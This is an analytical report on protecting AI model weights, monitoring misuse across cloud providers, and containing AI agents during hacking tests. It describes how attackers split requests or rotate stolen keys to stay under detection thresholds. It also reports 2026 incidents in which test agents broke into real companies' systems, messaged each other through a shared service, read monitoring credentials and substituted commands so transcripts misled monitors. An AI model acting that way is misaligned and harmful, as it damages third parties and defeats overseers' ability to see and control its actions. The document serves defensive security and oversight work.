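A limit on outgoing traffic can slow theft even after an attacker has reached the decrypted weights, because the weights are very large. A trillion weights stored at 16 bits (2 bytes) each take up 2 terabytes. A connection of 10 gigabits a second carries 1.25 gigabytes a second, so an attacker could copy them all in 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes. If the developer caps outgoing traffic at 10 megabytes a second, the same theft takes 200,000 seconds, or about 2.3 days.

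That is enough time for a security team to notice and cut the connection, but only if somebody is watching. A theft that began at six on a Friday evening would finish at about half past one on Monday morning. The thief could also shrink the file by rounding each weight to 4 bits, which would lower the model's quality somewhat but cut the time to 14 hours. If the cap applies to each machine separately, a thief who controls 50 machines could send a different slice from each and finish in 67 minutes, so the developer needs a cap on the total that leaves the site.

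RAND's experts disagreed sharply about limiting the output of systems that can reach the weights. Some thought limits extremely useful and nearly free of side effects, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. A tight cap makes sense for a service that sells text, because its normal output is small. A cluster that writes 100,000 tokens a second, at about 4 bytes each, sends out 0.4 megabytes a second, and copying 2 terabytes of weights at that rate would take 58 days. The concern about legitimate use is stronger for a research cluster, where engineers move unfinished models and large datasets between sites all day.

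The provider usually runs the network equipment, so it can raise the limit or plug in another cable. Anthropic has suggested adding a limit on the servers that hold readable weights, as part of the protected loader layer. The provider's network administrators could not lift that limit without changing software that the key server checks. The added limit would not stop somebody who read the weights directly from the machine's memory.

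### When the provider owns the building

In autumn 2025, several groups of academic researchers published physical attacks on confidential computing, including TEE.fail, WireTap and Battering RAM. The researchers placed a small circuit board between a server's memory and its processor to watch or alter the encrypted data. An attacker needed physical access to the machine, but the equipment cost around a thousand dollars or less.

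TEE.fail worked against recent server processors from Intel and AMD. These processors encrypt the same data at the same memory address into the same scrambled text every time, and the researchers used the repetitions to recover secret keys. Some of these keys are used to sign attestations, so anyone who has one can forge a statement that a machine is running approved software. The researchers showed that such forgery could also undermine the checks on Nvidia's AI chips. Intel and AMD said they had not designed these products to resist this kind of physical attack, and Nvidia's threat model also excludes physical attacks.

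This is a reasonable answer for most customers, because the provider's guards keep strangers away from the machines. It does not help a developer that uses confidential computing to protect itself from the provider, since the provider employs the guards. A forged attestation would also defeat the developer's own key server, which would send the key to the attacker's machine as if it were an enclave. To rule this out, the developer would need its own evidence from inside the hall, such as seals on the servers, cameras it controls or inspections by its own staff. These are easier to negotiate in a hall with a single tenant than in a shared data centre.

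Whether a provider would ever steal the weights is disputed. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, examined Anthropic's safety policy at the time, which promised to protect certain models from "corporate espionage teams". Because Claude was sold in many cloud regions, Habryka inferred that its weights were stored in many ordinary data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A senior executive at one of these companies could order staff to alter the access logs, or to send a new copy of the model to a machine they had prepared, and then to extract the weights by hand.

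Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that Anthropic applied the same level of protection in every cloud environment, and that he could not discuss particular partners. Another Anthropic employee said the policy excluded "sophisticated insiders", and that this term included executives at a cloud provider. He also doubted these companies had teams for stealing from their partners. Habryka objected that hardly anybody would take "insider" to mean another company's executive.

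They also disagreed about how many people the exclusion covered. Habryka had expected 50 to 100 and thought Anthropic's reading covered two or three thousand, while the Anthropic employee did not believe thousands of people at the partners had authorised access to the weights. Both could be right, because far more people can reach a machine than have permission to read what is on it. A developer can count the people it has authorised, but it has to ask the provider how many others could reach the hardware.

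Anthropic's statement that it relied on providers for physical and hypervisor security supports Habryka's technical argument. The evidence about motive is much weaker. Habryka guessed a 50% chance that one of the three companies had a capable team, and a 6% chance that one would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. A provider caught stealing would endanger its whole cloud business, and it already earns money from selling Claude. But the temptation to steal grows with the model's value, and a developer cannot measure that temptation from outside.

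Amazon trains its own Nova models and also hosts Anthropic's Claude. It runs Nova in its own data centres, so no other company holds Nova's weights, and the model's developers and the AWS administrators answer to the same management. Amazon still has to protect Nova from dishonest employees, so it has its own reason to restrict its operators properly, which also benefits Anthropic. These restrictions guard against individual employees, but Amazon's management could change them. Because Amazon owns Nova but competes with Anthropic, Anthropic has much more reason than Amazon's own model team to want the keys kept outside AWS.

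### From RAND's levels to current standards

The industry judges these defences in terms taken from a 2024 RAND study. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* reports that RAND interviewed 32 experts and identified 38 ways to steal weights. RAND defined five security levels, from SL1, meant to stop opportunistic criminals, to SL5, meant to stop the most capable states. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

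At SL4, RAND called for confidential computing and four independent layers of security, and said a developer should no longer trust software alone at critical points. SL5 doubles the layers to eight and requires a model's weights to stay on a network with no outside connection, in a room where everyone works under supervision, except when the model is serving customers. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels but much less about the highest. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, and others thought no defence would seriously hinder the top intelligence agencies.

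RAND wrote these measures for AI developers, but a developer that rents its machines cannot carry out all of them itself, because at the upper levels they include guarding the building, inspecting devices and disabling communications in the hardware. The developer can require these by contract, but the provider has to do them.

In May 2024, OpenAI proposed keeping weights encrypted until they reach an AI chip whose identity has been verified. It also called for stronger separation between tenants and better physical security in data centres. These proposals put much of the burden on chip makers and cloud companies.

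Current standards work includes data centre operators and chip suppliers, which are among the more than 50 participants in the SL5 Task Force, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) adds requirements to the US government's general catalogue of security controls. Its June 2026 update has 43 controls and is meant to provide protection against nation-states by 2028 or 2029. It starts with buildings, hardware and staff because these take years to plan.

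Its chapter on *Security Architecture* would require large changes from developers that rent computers. Each protected area for weights must sit within one facility, and its outgoing connection must be physically limited to a bandwidth too low for a thief to send the weights out. Transfers too large for that connection travel on encrypted disks. Anthropic, which runs Claude at many sites, would find this hard to follow for its main products, but could more easily do so for a dangerous model it had not yet released.

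The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is preparing its own additions to the same catalogue and names model weights among the components to protect. But its January draft for predictive AI (NIST, 2026) assumes systems that need only a moderate level of protection, which is far below SL5.

Keys and enclaves also cannot protect some secrets. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the idea of security levels to the techniques that make models better, which a person can pass on in a short conversation or pick up from a screen. A provider's engineers who help a developer tune its training runs may learn such techniques as part of their normal work.

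### What developers tell the public

Developers publish little about how they protect weights on other companies' machines. According to an older statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, Microsoft was OpenAI's technology partner, and third parties reached OpenAI's most capable models only through an online service, which kept the weights under control. Google now runs OpenAI models as well, so more companies have OpenAI's weights on their machines.

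Their safety policies are not much more informative. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. The scores cover far more than weight security, and they measure written commitments, so a company with good defences and a vague policy would do badly. Despite Cohere's low score, its list of what an operator can still do to Model Vault is more specific than anything in Clinton's reply to Habryka.

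Clinton had a fair reason to say so little, because details about a particular data centre could help a thief. But a developer could say which company holds the keys in each arrangement, whether an outside firm has checked the release of keys, and whether its security promises cover the provider's own staff. Disclosing this would give thieves little help, and customers and regulators would learn whether the developer has kept control of its weights or is trusting the provider to protect them.

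## Who should watch for misuse when the model is sold through another company's cloud?

People can misuse a model without stealing its weights. They can open an account, or take over somebody else's, and send requests as any customer does. Someone has to review those requests to catch them, but on a managed platform such as Bedrock, the cloud company receives the requests and the developer usually doesn't see them.

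### What monitoring involves

Abuse monitoring consists of several jobs, which different companies can do. The first is running real-time classifiers, which can block a prompt or an answer. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, AWS said that a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, would respond instead to harmful prompts about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or health. Such classifiers don't need stored text, so they work even for customers with zero data retention.

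Checks that examine one request at a time can miss attacks that only show up across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* uses this example to explain why the company wants prompts and responses from its most capable models retained for 30 days. Espionage and extortion campaigns pose the same problem, because each request may look like ordinary programming. Someone therefore has to store the transcripts, and someone has to run software that compares them.

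The software that flags possible misuse makes mistakes, so a person needs to read what it flags. For example, a bank's engineers testing their own defences may send many of the same requests as a criminal. If the reviewer finds misuse, somebody has to warn the customer, or limit or suspend the account.

### Why a divided view misses attacks

Suppose each of an attacker's requests adds 0.1 to a suspicion score, and a reviewer gets an alert when the score reaches 5. A real system would weigh requests in a more complicated way. If the attacker sends 60 requests through one account, the score reaches 6 and the reviewer gets an alert. If the attacker sends 30 requests through each of two clouds that don't share information, the score on each cloud reaches only 3 and nobody gets an alert.

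The attacker can hide the same 60 requests in other ways.

| How the attacker sends 60 requests | Highest score anyone sees | Alert? |
|---|---|---|
| One account on one cloud, within a week | 6 | Yes |
| Two clouds, 30 requests each | 3 | No |
| Twelve accounts that nobody has linked, 5 requests each | 0.5 | No |
| One account, one request a day, with records deleted after 30 days | 3 | No |

Each cloud could lower its threshold to 3. That would catch the attacker who used two clouds, but it would also flag an honest security team that sends 40 such requests a month and scores 4. Splitting the monitoring between clouds therefore causes either more missed attacks or more false alarms.

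The two clouds could instead send their scores to the developer, which would add 3 and 3. This would protect the customers' text, but the developer would have to know that both scores belonged to the same person. An attacker with two stolen accounts would appear under two victims' names, and the best evidence linking the accounts may be in the transcripts, such as the same list of targets or the same unusual piece of code.

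### What attackers did in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a campaign of this kind. A group of Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, targeted roughly 50 organisations in business and government. They used Claude to run "agent swarms", in which a lead agent divided the work among many other agents. The group saved its target lists and stolen passwords so that each new session could pick up where the last one stopped.

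The operators took student data from an education company and citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency. They also got into a retailer's production systems. Another part of the operation searched network equipment for unknown flaws, and one of its automated workflows found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Anthropic banned the accounts and added monitoring for related activity.

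An investigator who saw only one of the group's agents might have taken its work for a routine security test, so the case is good evidence for analyzing activity across requests. It is weaker evidence for Anthropic's new retention rule, which applies only to Fable and Mythos, because none of the cyber operations Anthropic described ran on those models. The attackers used the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which eligible customers can still use with zero data retention.

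Stolen credentials make it harder to watch for misuse. Software usually reaches a model with an API key, a long password that identifies the customer's account. Anthropic says a thief can sell a stolen key, use computing power at the victim's expense, and avoid being identified because the activity appears under the victim's name.

Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters stole AI keys while breaking into companies, then used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks entirely on stolen keys. The hacktivist wrote a scanner to find keys exposed in public software packages, and rotated between the keys so that the attacks blended in with the key owners' normal traffic.

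A third attacker tricked an AI company's automated testing system into revealing its keys to several developers' models, then tried similar techniques on about 30 AI companies in four days. The attacker wanted access to an unreleased Claude model but never got it. Anthropic says that in all these cases the thieves took the keys from its customers and did not break into Anthropic's systems.

Bedrock customers reach the model with their cloud credentials, so a stolen cloud login can give a thief the same access to it as a stolen API key. In one of the ShinyHunters intrusions, the intruder went from a single stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud environment in about three hours. Anthropic doesn't report that the intruder used the victim's account to run a model, but that much control would have allowed it.

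Each company would notice a different sign of the theft. AWS could see a login from an unfamiliar address or an account suddenly using a new service. The customer would know that none of its engineers was working on the task. Anthropic would be more likely to recognise a technique it had seen in another attack, but only if it could see the requests or somebody described them.

### How the rules on Bedrock changed

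For every Claude model before Fable 5, prompts and responses on Bedrock stayed with AWS, and Anthropic never saw them. According to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic*, Bedrock passed customers' legal and security reviews because of that guarantee. AWS has not changed the rules for those earlier models.

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 for general sale, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of vetted customers. To use either model on Bedrock, customers had to turn on a setting called provider_data_share, which let AWS share prompts and responses with Anthropic. Anthropic required this data to be stored for 30 days, with human review. AWS warned customers that "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary".

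Anthropic's support article said data retained through Bedrock stayed in AWS. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher at Securosis, pointed out the contradiction. He thought both statements could be true if AWS kept the files and Anthropic's classifiers and reviewers read them there, but neither company had given customers a clear written answer.

Farris argued that where the files were stored mattered less than Anthropic's access to them. Once Anthropic's staff could read flagged text, a customer's lawyers had to treat Anthropic as another company that processed its data. They had to amend contracts, update the list of such companies and check the legal basis for each use of the model. European customers also had to consider the CLOUD Act, a US law that can require American companies to hand over data stored abroad. Bedrock customers already faced that risk because AWS is American, but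 now a second company could receive such a demand.

InfoQ collected similar complaints from customers. One had health records covered by a privacy agreement with AWS, as US health law required, but had no such agreement with Anthropic. A German user called the change a deal breaker. These comments came from a public forum, so they don't show how many customers left or stayed with an older model.

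Farris also criticised how AWS introduced the change. Anyone with the right permissions could turn on sharing for a whole account with a single command, and security teams had no advance notice. At launch, AWS published instructions for turning the setting on, but the instructions for blocking it across an organisation came later. Three days after the rule took effect, Anthropic asked AWS to withdraw both models, citing a US export-control directive.

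Anthropic had written that the policy would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", according to Metz in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. It also saw a real risk to its business, especially if competitors did not follow.

AWS replaced the arrangement on Bedrock within three months. When Fable 5.1 arrived on 1 September, customers had to choose a setting called aws_review. Under this setting, AWS stores the prompts and responses and its own staff carry out the safety review, according to HKU SPACE's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*, a repost of AWS's launch notice. Using the model no longer required any sharing with Anthropic.

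AWS's current documentation confirms the change. *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says that AWS keeps all Fable traffic for up to 30 days, scans it automatically with classifiers and does not share it with model developers. AWS staff may read what the classifiers flag. AWS's *Data retention* goes further and allows AWS to review "any request" to a Fable model. A customer with strict confidentiality duties should ask AWS which version applies.

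AWS still has the old provider_data_share setting, but calls it a legacy setting and says that sharing with developers "is not supported today". If AWS restored sharing, it could use the permission left by customers who turned the setting on in June and never changed it. AWS advises these customers to switch to aws_review where they can.

Anthropic sets the terms for misuse monitoring on Bedrock but can't see how well AWS carries it out. It made human review a condition of selling Fable there, and it decides which Claude customers on Bedrock qualify for zero data retention. AWS stores the traffic, runs the scans and reads the results.

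### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

Also on 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), another option for customers that did not want either company to read their text. Anthropic said in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that it had designed EFS with more than 100 customers, including large US banks, and with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The public beta opened to eligible customers on 23 November.

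The customer provides storage in its own cloud account and an encryption key that it controls. When someone uses the model, the service writes an encrypted record of the exchange to that storage, then deletes its temporary copy. Anthropic's software examines the stored records in occasional 15-minute scans, according to Metz. It looks for patterns such as an attempt to develop a cyberattack or signs that someone has stolen the customer's credentials.

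If the software finds possible misuse, it creates a file called a Safety Case. Abdullahi writes in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* that the file lists the type of harm, the status of the case and the ID numbers of the flagged transcripts, but not the prompts or responses. The customer's security team investigates and reports back to Anthropic. Jon Turow, who leads Anthropic's safeguards for its most advanced models, told Metz that Anthropic also gets an alert but cannot open the related data.

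Who operates the safeguards depends on the service. On Bedrock and on the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud company operates them and the data never leaves its environment, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*. It is therefore unclear whether Anthropic gets the same alerts from Bedrock as from its own platform.

It is also unclear how much of a flagged transcript the customer can read. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that the stored records can include the model's reasoning as well as the prompts and responses, and are in a protected form that the customer's staff cannot read directly. A security team may therefore have to look up the transcript numbers in its own application's logs. If the application kept no logs, or a thief used the key outside the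 application, the team might have little to examine.

On Anthropic's own platform, the beta covers only requests sent through the main interface for messages. Exame notes that the beta does not automatically extend to uploaded files, batch jobs or agents that Anthropic hosts.

Customers waiting for EFS currently get less monitoring than any other users of these models. Eligible organisations can use Fable with zero data retention for their own internal work, an arrangement that AWS's documentation says will end on Bedrock on 31 December 2026. Anthropic's *Covered Models* states that real-time classifiers still apply to their traffic. But there are no stored transcripts to compare, so an attacker who steals a key from one of these organisations can spread an attack over many requests with less risk of detection than one who steals a key from a small firm on the standard terms.

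### Who does each job now

The table shows the arrangements for Fable models. "Standard" means the default 30 days of retention, and "Unclear" means Anthropic's retention policy doesn't settle the question. The last column lists the company that holds the customer's account.

| Service | Stores the text | Scans it | May read flagged text | Gets the alert | Can suspend the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
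| Claude Platform, standard | Anthropic | Anthropic | A few approved Anthropic reviewers | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Claude Platform, EFS | Customer | Anthropic | Customer, perhaps only from its own logs | Customer, and Anthropic without the text | Anthropic |
| Bedrock, standard | AWS | AWS | AWS reviewers | AWS | AWS |
| Bedrock, EFS | Customer, in its AWS account | AWS, with Anthropic's software | Customer, perhaps only from its own logs | Customer; unclear for Anthropic | AWS |
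| Google-managed Claude, standard | Google | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Google |
| Google-managed Claude, EFS | Customer, in its Google Cloud account | Google, with Anthropic's software | Customer, perhaps only from its own logs | Customer; unclear for Anthropic | Google |
| Microsoft Foundry, standard | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Microsoft |

Claude Platform on AWS works like Anthropic's own platform. Microsoft Foundry, which sells Claude through Azure, does not yet support EFS. Anthropic tells Foundry customers to set up retention for each Azure subscription. It doesn't promise them that the data stays with Microsoft, though it makes the equivalent promise for AWS and Google.

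The power to suspend customers is less settled than the last column suggests. AWS can suspend a customer that breaks AWS's terms or the model developer's terms, or that ignores AWS's questions. Anthropic says its own enforcement systems apply to all Fable traffic, but it does not explain how it would act against a Bedrock customer whose requests it cannot see.

### How OpenAI handles the same problem

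OpenAI previewed its system, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August. At the time it looked like a clear alternative to Anthropic's policy, and Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the two. The companies' systems have become very similar since EFS launched.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes two ways to store text. The customer can keep it on its own infrastructure, or OpenAI can store it encrypted with a key the customer controls. In either case, automated systems look for patterns across related interactions, and they can also look for an agent that keeps working after its user has told it to stop.

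When the system finds a risk, the customer gets the full alert and OpenAI learns only its category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. A customer that wants to appeal can share the flagged text. This gives honest customers a reason to cooperate, but a customer with something to hide can refuse and accept the penalty.

OpenAI has also kept a way to read the text in serious cases. Under a rule called Safety Retention, it can end a customer's zero data retention for particular models when reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It must first notify the customer in writing, and its staff may then read the requests that its classifiers flag. The notice is fair to an honest company whose key someone has stolen, but it would also warn a dishonest company to stop or move elsewhere.

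On Bedrock, AWS treats OpenAI's models differently from Fable. For most OpenAI models, it keeps only the traffic that a classifier has flagged, for up to 30 days, and scans it automatically. Eligible customers can ask AWS to keep nothing. AWS does not share the retained text with OpenAI.

Storing only flagged requests is better for privacy, but it makes misuse spread across many requests harder to detect. In the earlier example, a classifier might flag none of the 60 requests because none looks suspicious enough on its own. AWS would then store none of them, and a later scan would produce a score of zero. The rule that keeps all Fable traffic avoids this problem, but it requires storing a great deal of harmless text.

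OpenAI's published controls cover its own API, where it keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default. Customers who buy OpenAI's models through Azure have to check Microsoft's terms to find out who reads flagged traffic there.

Metz reports that OpenAI is also testing a stricter approach, called private inference, that would hide prompts and responses from the company even while its model was processing them. Safety checks would then have to run inside the protected system. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads this work at OpenAI, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. In an appeal, for example, OpenAI would have to judge whether its classifier had made a mistake without seeing the content it had classified.

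### Who should read a flagged transcript?

Customers have good reasons to keep their text from the developer. Law firms hold privileged documents, banks hold information that could move markets, and drug companies hold reports about patients. These customers often have staff who are trained and cleared to review such material. Anthropic found that many of them accepted the need for a human reviewer but wanted to use one of their own people. Its evidence comes from the mostly large, well-staffed companies that helped design EFS.

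The customer's staff also know the context, a point Wang made about agents' actions. They can ask the engineer who sent the requests whether the company had approved a security test. If the developer doesn't store every customer's transcripts, nobody can steal them all from one place.

Strict rules can also reduce how much traffic a developer can monitor. If the developer insists on keeping transcripts for 30 days so it can read them, a customer that cannot accept this may stay with an older model or move to a competitor that offers zero retention. The developer would then see none of that customer's traffic.

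There is also a case for having the cloud company watch for misuse. AWS has information that Anthropic lacks, such as sign-in records and the customer's use of other cloud services, and it can see one account's use of several developers' models. This makes it well placed to detect stolen cloud credentials, but it still needs the developer to supply and update the classifiers.

But when only the customer may read a flagged transcript, it is harder to trace an attacker across accounts and warn all the victims. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that attackers had used Claude to carry out most of a cyber-espionage campaign. According to Fortune (2025), Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation. It banned accounts as it found them, warned the affected organisations and worked with the authorities. A customer that finds a stolen key in its own records can cancel the key, but it cannot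 see the attacker's other accounts and may not think to warn the other victims.

EFS may make such an investigation much harder because each customer's records are stored separately and encrypted with a separate key. If an attacker uses keys from ten companies, Anthropic may get ten alerts about cyber misuse and be unable to tell whether they involve one attacker or ten. It could ask all ten customers for the transcripts, but some would refuse, and others would need weeks to consult their lawyers.

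The developer also learns less about misuse. Anthropic says it used what it found in each of the September cases to strengthen its safeguards. With EFS, it agrees not to train its models or classifiers on customers' data, and its staff can't read the transcripts to work out how an attacker got past a classifier. It can still count the alerts and read the customers' reports, but a bank's security team may not notice the detail that an expert on Claude would find most useful.

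Sometimes the customer is the wrong party to carry out the investigation. The culprit may be a senior employee, or the company itself may be doing something harmful. An intruder may also have taken over the cloud account that holds the evidence. The ShinyHunters intruder who gained full control of a victim's cloud in three hours might have been able to delete the stored records, read the alerts or change who received them. Turow says Anthropic gets its own alert, which is one of the most valuable features of the design because an intruder in the customer's account can't intercept it.

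A developer can let customers hold the text, but it should still get an alert for every serious case on every cloud, with enough technical detail to link related cases. It should set a deadline for the customer to reply and limit the account if the customer misses it. For the worst cases, it also needs someone other than the customer to read the transcript. That could be the developer's own staff, under a rule like OpenAI's Safety Retention, or an outside reviewer that both companies have approved in advance.

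The deadline matters most for small customers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* warned security managers that they now had to staff the alert queue. A large bank has people on duty all night, but a small firm might not open an alert until Monday morning. The hacktivist used stolen keys for attacks for a month, which suggests that many owners don't notice such a theft by themselves. For customers without a security team, it would be safer to block the key automatically when the software finds strong signs of theft and let the owner ask for it back.

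## Who should contain models that act on outside machines, and record what they do?

In 2026, AI agents broke into real companies' systems that nobody had told them to attack. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were having their models' hacking skills tested, and the agents went beyond the test machines. Anthropic and OpenAI had switched off their usual misuse classifiers to measure what the models could do. That left containment as their main protection, and they needed records to find out afterwards what the agents had done.

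### What containment consists of

Suppose a developer wants to test whether its model can break into a fictional company's server. It puts the agent and the server in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Network isolation determines which addresses the agent can reach. In this test, the agent needs to reach only the server and the service that runs the model, so firewall rules should block everything else.

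Containment should also block indirect routes out of a sandbox. In its August 2026 technical report on the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, OpenAI said that its test agents had no direct internet access but could fetch software packages from an internal service that was connected to the internet. Many sandboxes shared this service, and agents that were supposed to be isolated also used it to exchange messages.

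Permissions determine what an agent can do with the systems it reaches. A test agent shouldn't hold a password that works outside the test or be able to change its own firewall rules. OpenAI had given many research agents the same login to the package service and stopped giving it to new workloads in July.

Developers also separate tests from live systems, so that a mistake in a test can't damage a working service. Anthropic ran its tests on dedicated machines with no access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data. This protected Anthropic and its customers, but not other companies on the internet.

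On rented machines, the provider's software enforces many of these limits, but the account administrator, which may be the developer or an outside evaluator, writes the rules. When a customer runs an agent on its own network, the customer writes the rules.

### Records of what an agent did

If an agent gets into a stranger's database, an investigator needs several kinds of record to work out what happened. Control-plane records show who opened a network route or created an account. Network flow records show which machine connected to which address and how much data it sent, but usually not the content. Host records show which programs ran on a machine and which gained extra privileges. The agent's transcript contains its commands, their results, its messages and its written reasoning.

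| Record | Who produces it | Who could alter or lose it | How the developer gets its own copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control-plane actions | The provider | The provider, or an account administrator who switches logging off | Export it continuously to an account with different administrators |
| Network flows | The provider, or whoever runs the firewall | The same company, or an administrator who never turned the record on | Export the provider's record and run its own gateway as a second source |
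| Host activity | Whoever controls the operating system | An intruder or agent with full control of the machine | Send each event off the machine at once, to storage that the machine can't erase |
| Agents' actions and messages | The company running the test software | That company, or an agent that can write to the log | Record requests and answers where the model runs, as well as in the sandbox |

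If the developer runs the model and an evaluator runs the sandbox, the developer can keep its own copy of the transcript, but it needs the evaluator's agreement to get the network and host records.

The developer should store its copies of the records where the agents cannot access them. On 19 July, agents in OpenAI's environment read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. An agent with such credentials might be able to switch off the monitoring.

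A transcript can also mislead even if no one has edited it. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two staff of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They found that agents had worked out how to run a different command from the one they appeared to run. About 7% of the transcripts they checked contained such a substitution, always on a small scale.

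OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed to manipulate the record of agents' actions affected the logs its graders and monitors receive. The two findings are compatible if the log correctly preserved the command the agent appeared to give. A host record could expose the substitution by showing which program the machine started.

### When the provider's logs fail

Two older cases at Microsoft show the risk of relying on a cloud company's logs. In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China read email in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board reported in 2024 that the hackers had reached the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. The State Department noticed first, through an alert it had written for unusual mailbox access, and told Microsoft. The alert used a detailed log that Microsoft included only in its more expensive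 plans.

Customers on cheaper plans did not get that log and could not have written the same alert. Microsoft produced the records, but a customer that paid for them and knew its own staff's habits made better use of them than Microsoft did. Microsoft later gave more customers access to detailed logs at no extra charge. A developer that rents computers should therefore ask which logs its contract includes and turn them on before it needs them.

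Paying for logs doesn't help if the provider fails to collect them. For more than two weeks in September 2024, a fault in Microsoft's log-collecting software left gaps in some customers' security logs. The affected services included Entra, which handles sign-ins, and Sentinel, which searches logs for signs of an attack.

Only a record from another source, such as the customer's own gateway or host sensors, could have filled those gaps. An exported copy would have had the same gaps, because the missing entries never reached the system that customers export from. A developer should also set an alert for when log entries stop arriving, since a busy cluster that suddenly logs nothing is more likely to have a broken logger than to be idle.

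### What happened in the tests

Irregular, a security company that tests models for developers, ran the environments in most of the 2026 cases. According to ComplexDiscovery, it used to be called Pattern Labs, and it wrote the white paper on protected hardware with Anthropic under that name.

| Case | Who ran the environment | Who was watching | Who noticed first | When the developer knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
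| Anthropic, three incidents, the earliest in April | Irregular | Nobody in real time | Anthropic | 23–24 July, about three months after the earliest |
| Anthropic, fourth incident, January | Irregular | Nobody in real time | Anthropic | August, about seven months later |
| Google, May | Irregular | Unclear | Irregular | End of July, at least two months later |
| Meta | Irregular | Unclear | Unclear | Irregular told affected developers in late July |
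| OpenAI and Hugging Face, 11–13 July | OpenAI | OpenAI's security staff, using automatic alerts | Hugging Face | 20 July, nine days after the break-in began |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that Anthropic told Claude the environment was a simulation with no internet access. But internet access was on because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. In one case, Claude reached a real company's database and several hundred rows of its data. In another, it published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran. The automatic security system of the public registry, which had no part in the test, removed the package after about an hour, before Anthropic or Irregular noticed anything.

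Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face case on 21 July. It reviewed 141,006 test runs, found six in which Claude had broken into real systems, and notified Irregular and the three affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it could reach had not noticed anything. In a follow-up letter to the company, the office of US Representative Casar wrote that nothing in its answers suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

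That criticism is fair, since Anthropic already had the transcripts but searched them only after another company's disclosure prompted it to. The first search also missed a set of runs that had internet access. Anthropic found these runs in August while gathering transcripts for METR, and the fourth incident was among them. According to its later assessment, Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Automatic checks picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found no further case of similar severity.

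The assessment also corrected the July account, which had said that Claude attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise. Anthropic had based this on Claude's written reasoning, but a transcript is much weaker evidence of why a model acted than of what it wrote and did. After rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, Anthropic concluded that Claude had tended to disregard signs that the internet was real.

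Google's Gemini model entered three companies' systems in May, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). It guessed a password in one case and used credentials it had found in public files in the other two. Google said the model stopped each time it identified the company as real. Google made sure the three companies knew, but did not tell the public until the Wall Street Journal reported the break-ins in September. It gave as its reason that the model had done no damage.

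Gemini stopped, which was better than continuing, but it had already entered the systems, so the containment had failed. If the first developer to discover the fault had kept it private, the others might not have checked their own tests.

Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had all compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular. Meta said that its model had not escaped a secure testing space or carried out an advanced attack, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Meta's statement doesn't show that its containment worked, because a model with an open connection to outside machines can reach them without escaping.

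Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* confirms that internet access was on by mistake and gives two reasons why nobody noticed. The incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, often hundreds of steps into a run. Hacking-test logs are also full of attacks, so ordinary security software flags nearly everything in them.

This explains why the transcripts were hard to check, but a test with no internet access has a simpler warning sign. Its network flow records should contain no outside addresses, so a single one should raise an alarm, whatever the agent is doing. The check is harder when a test needs the internet, because somebody has to judge each connection. Irregular says some tests would be unrealistic without internet access. The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately allowed it in one of its own tests and, according to ComplexDiscovery, reported 19 unsanctioned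 actions by agents.

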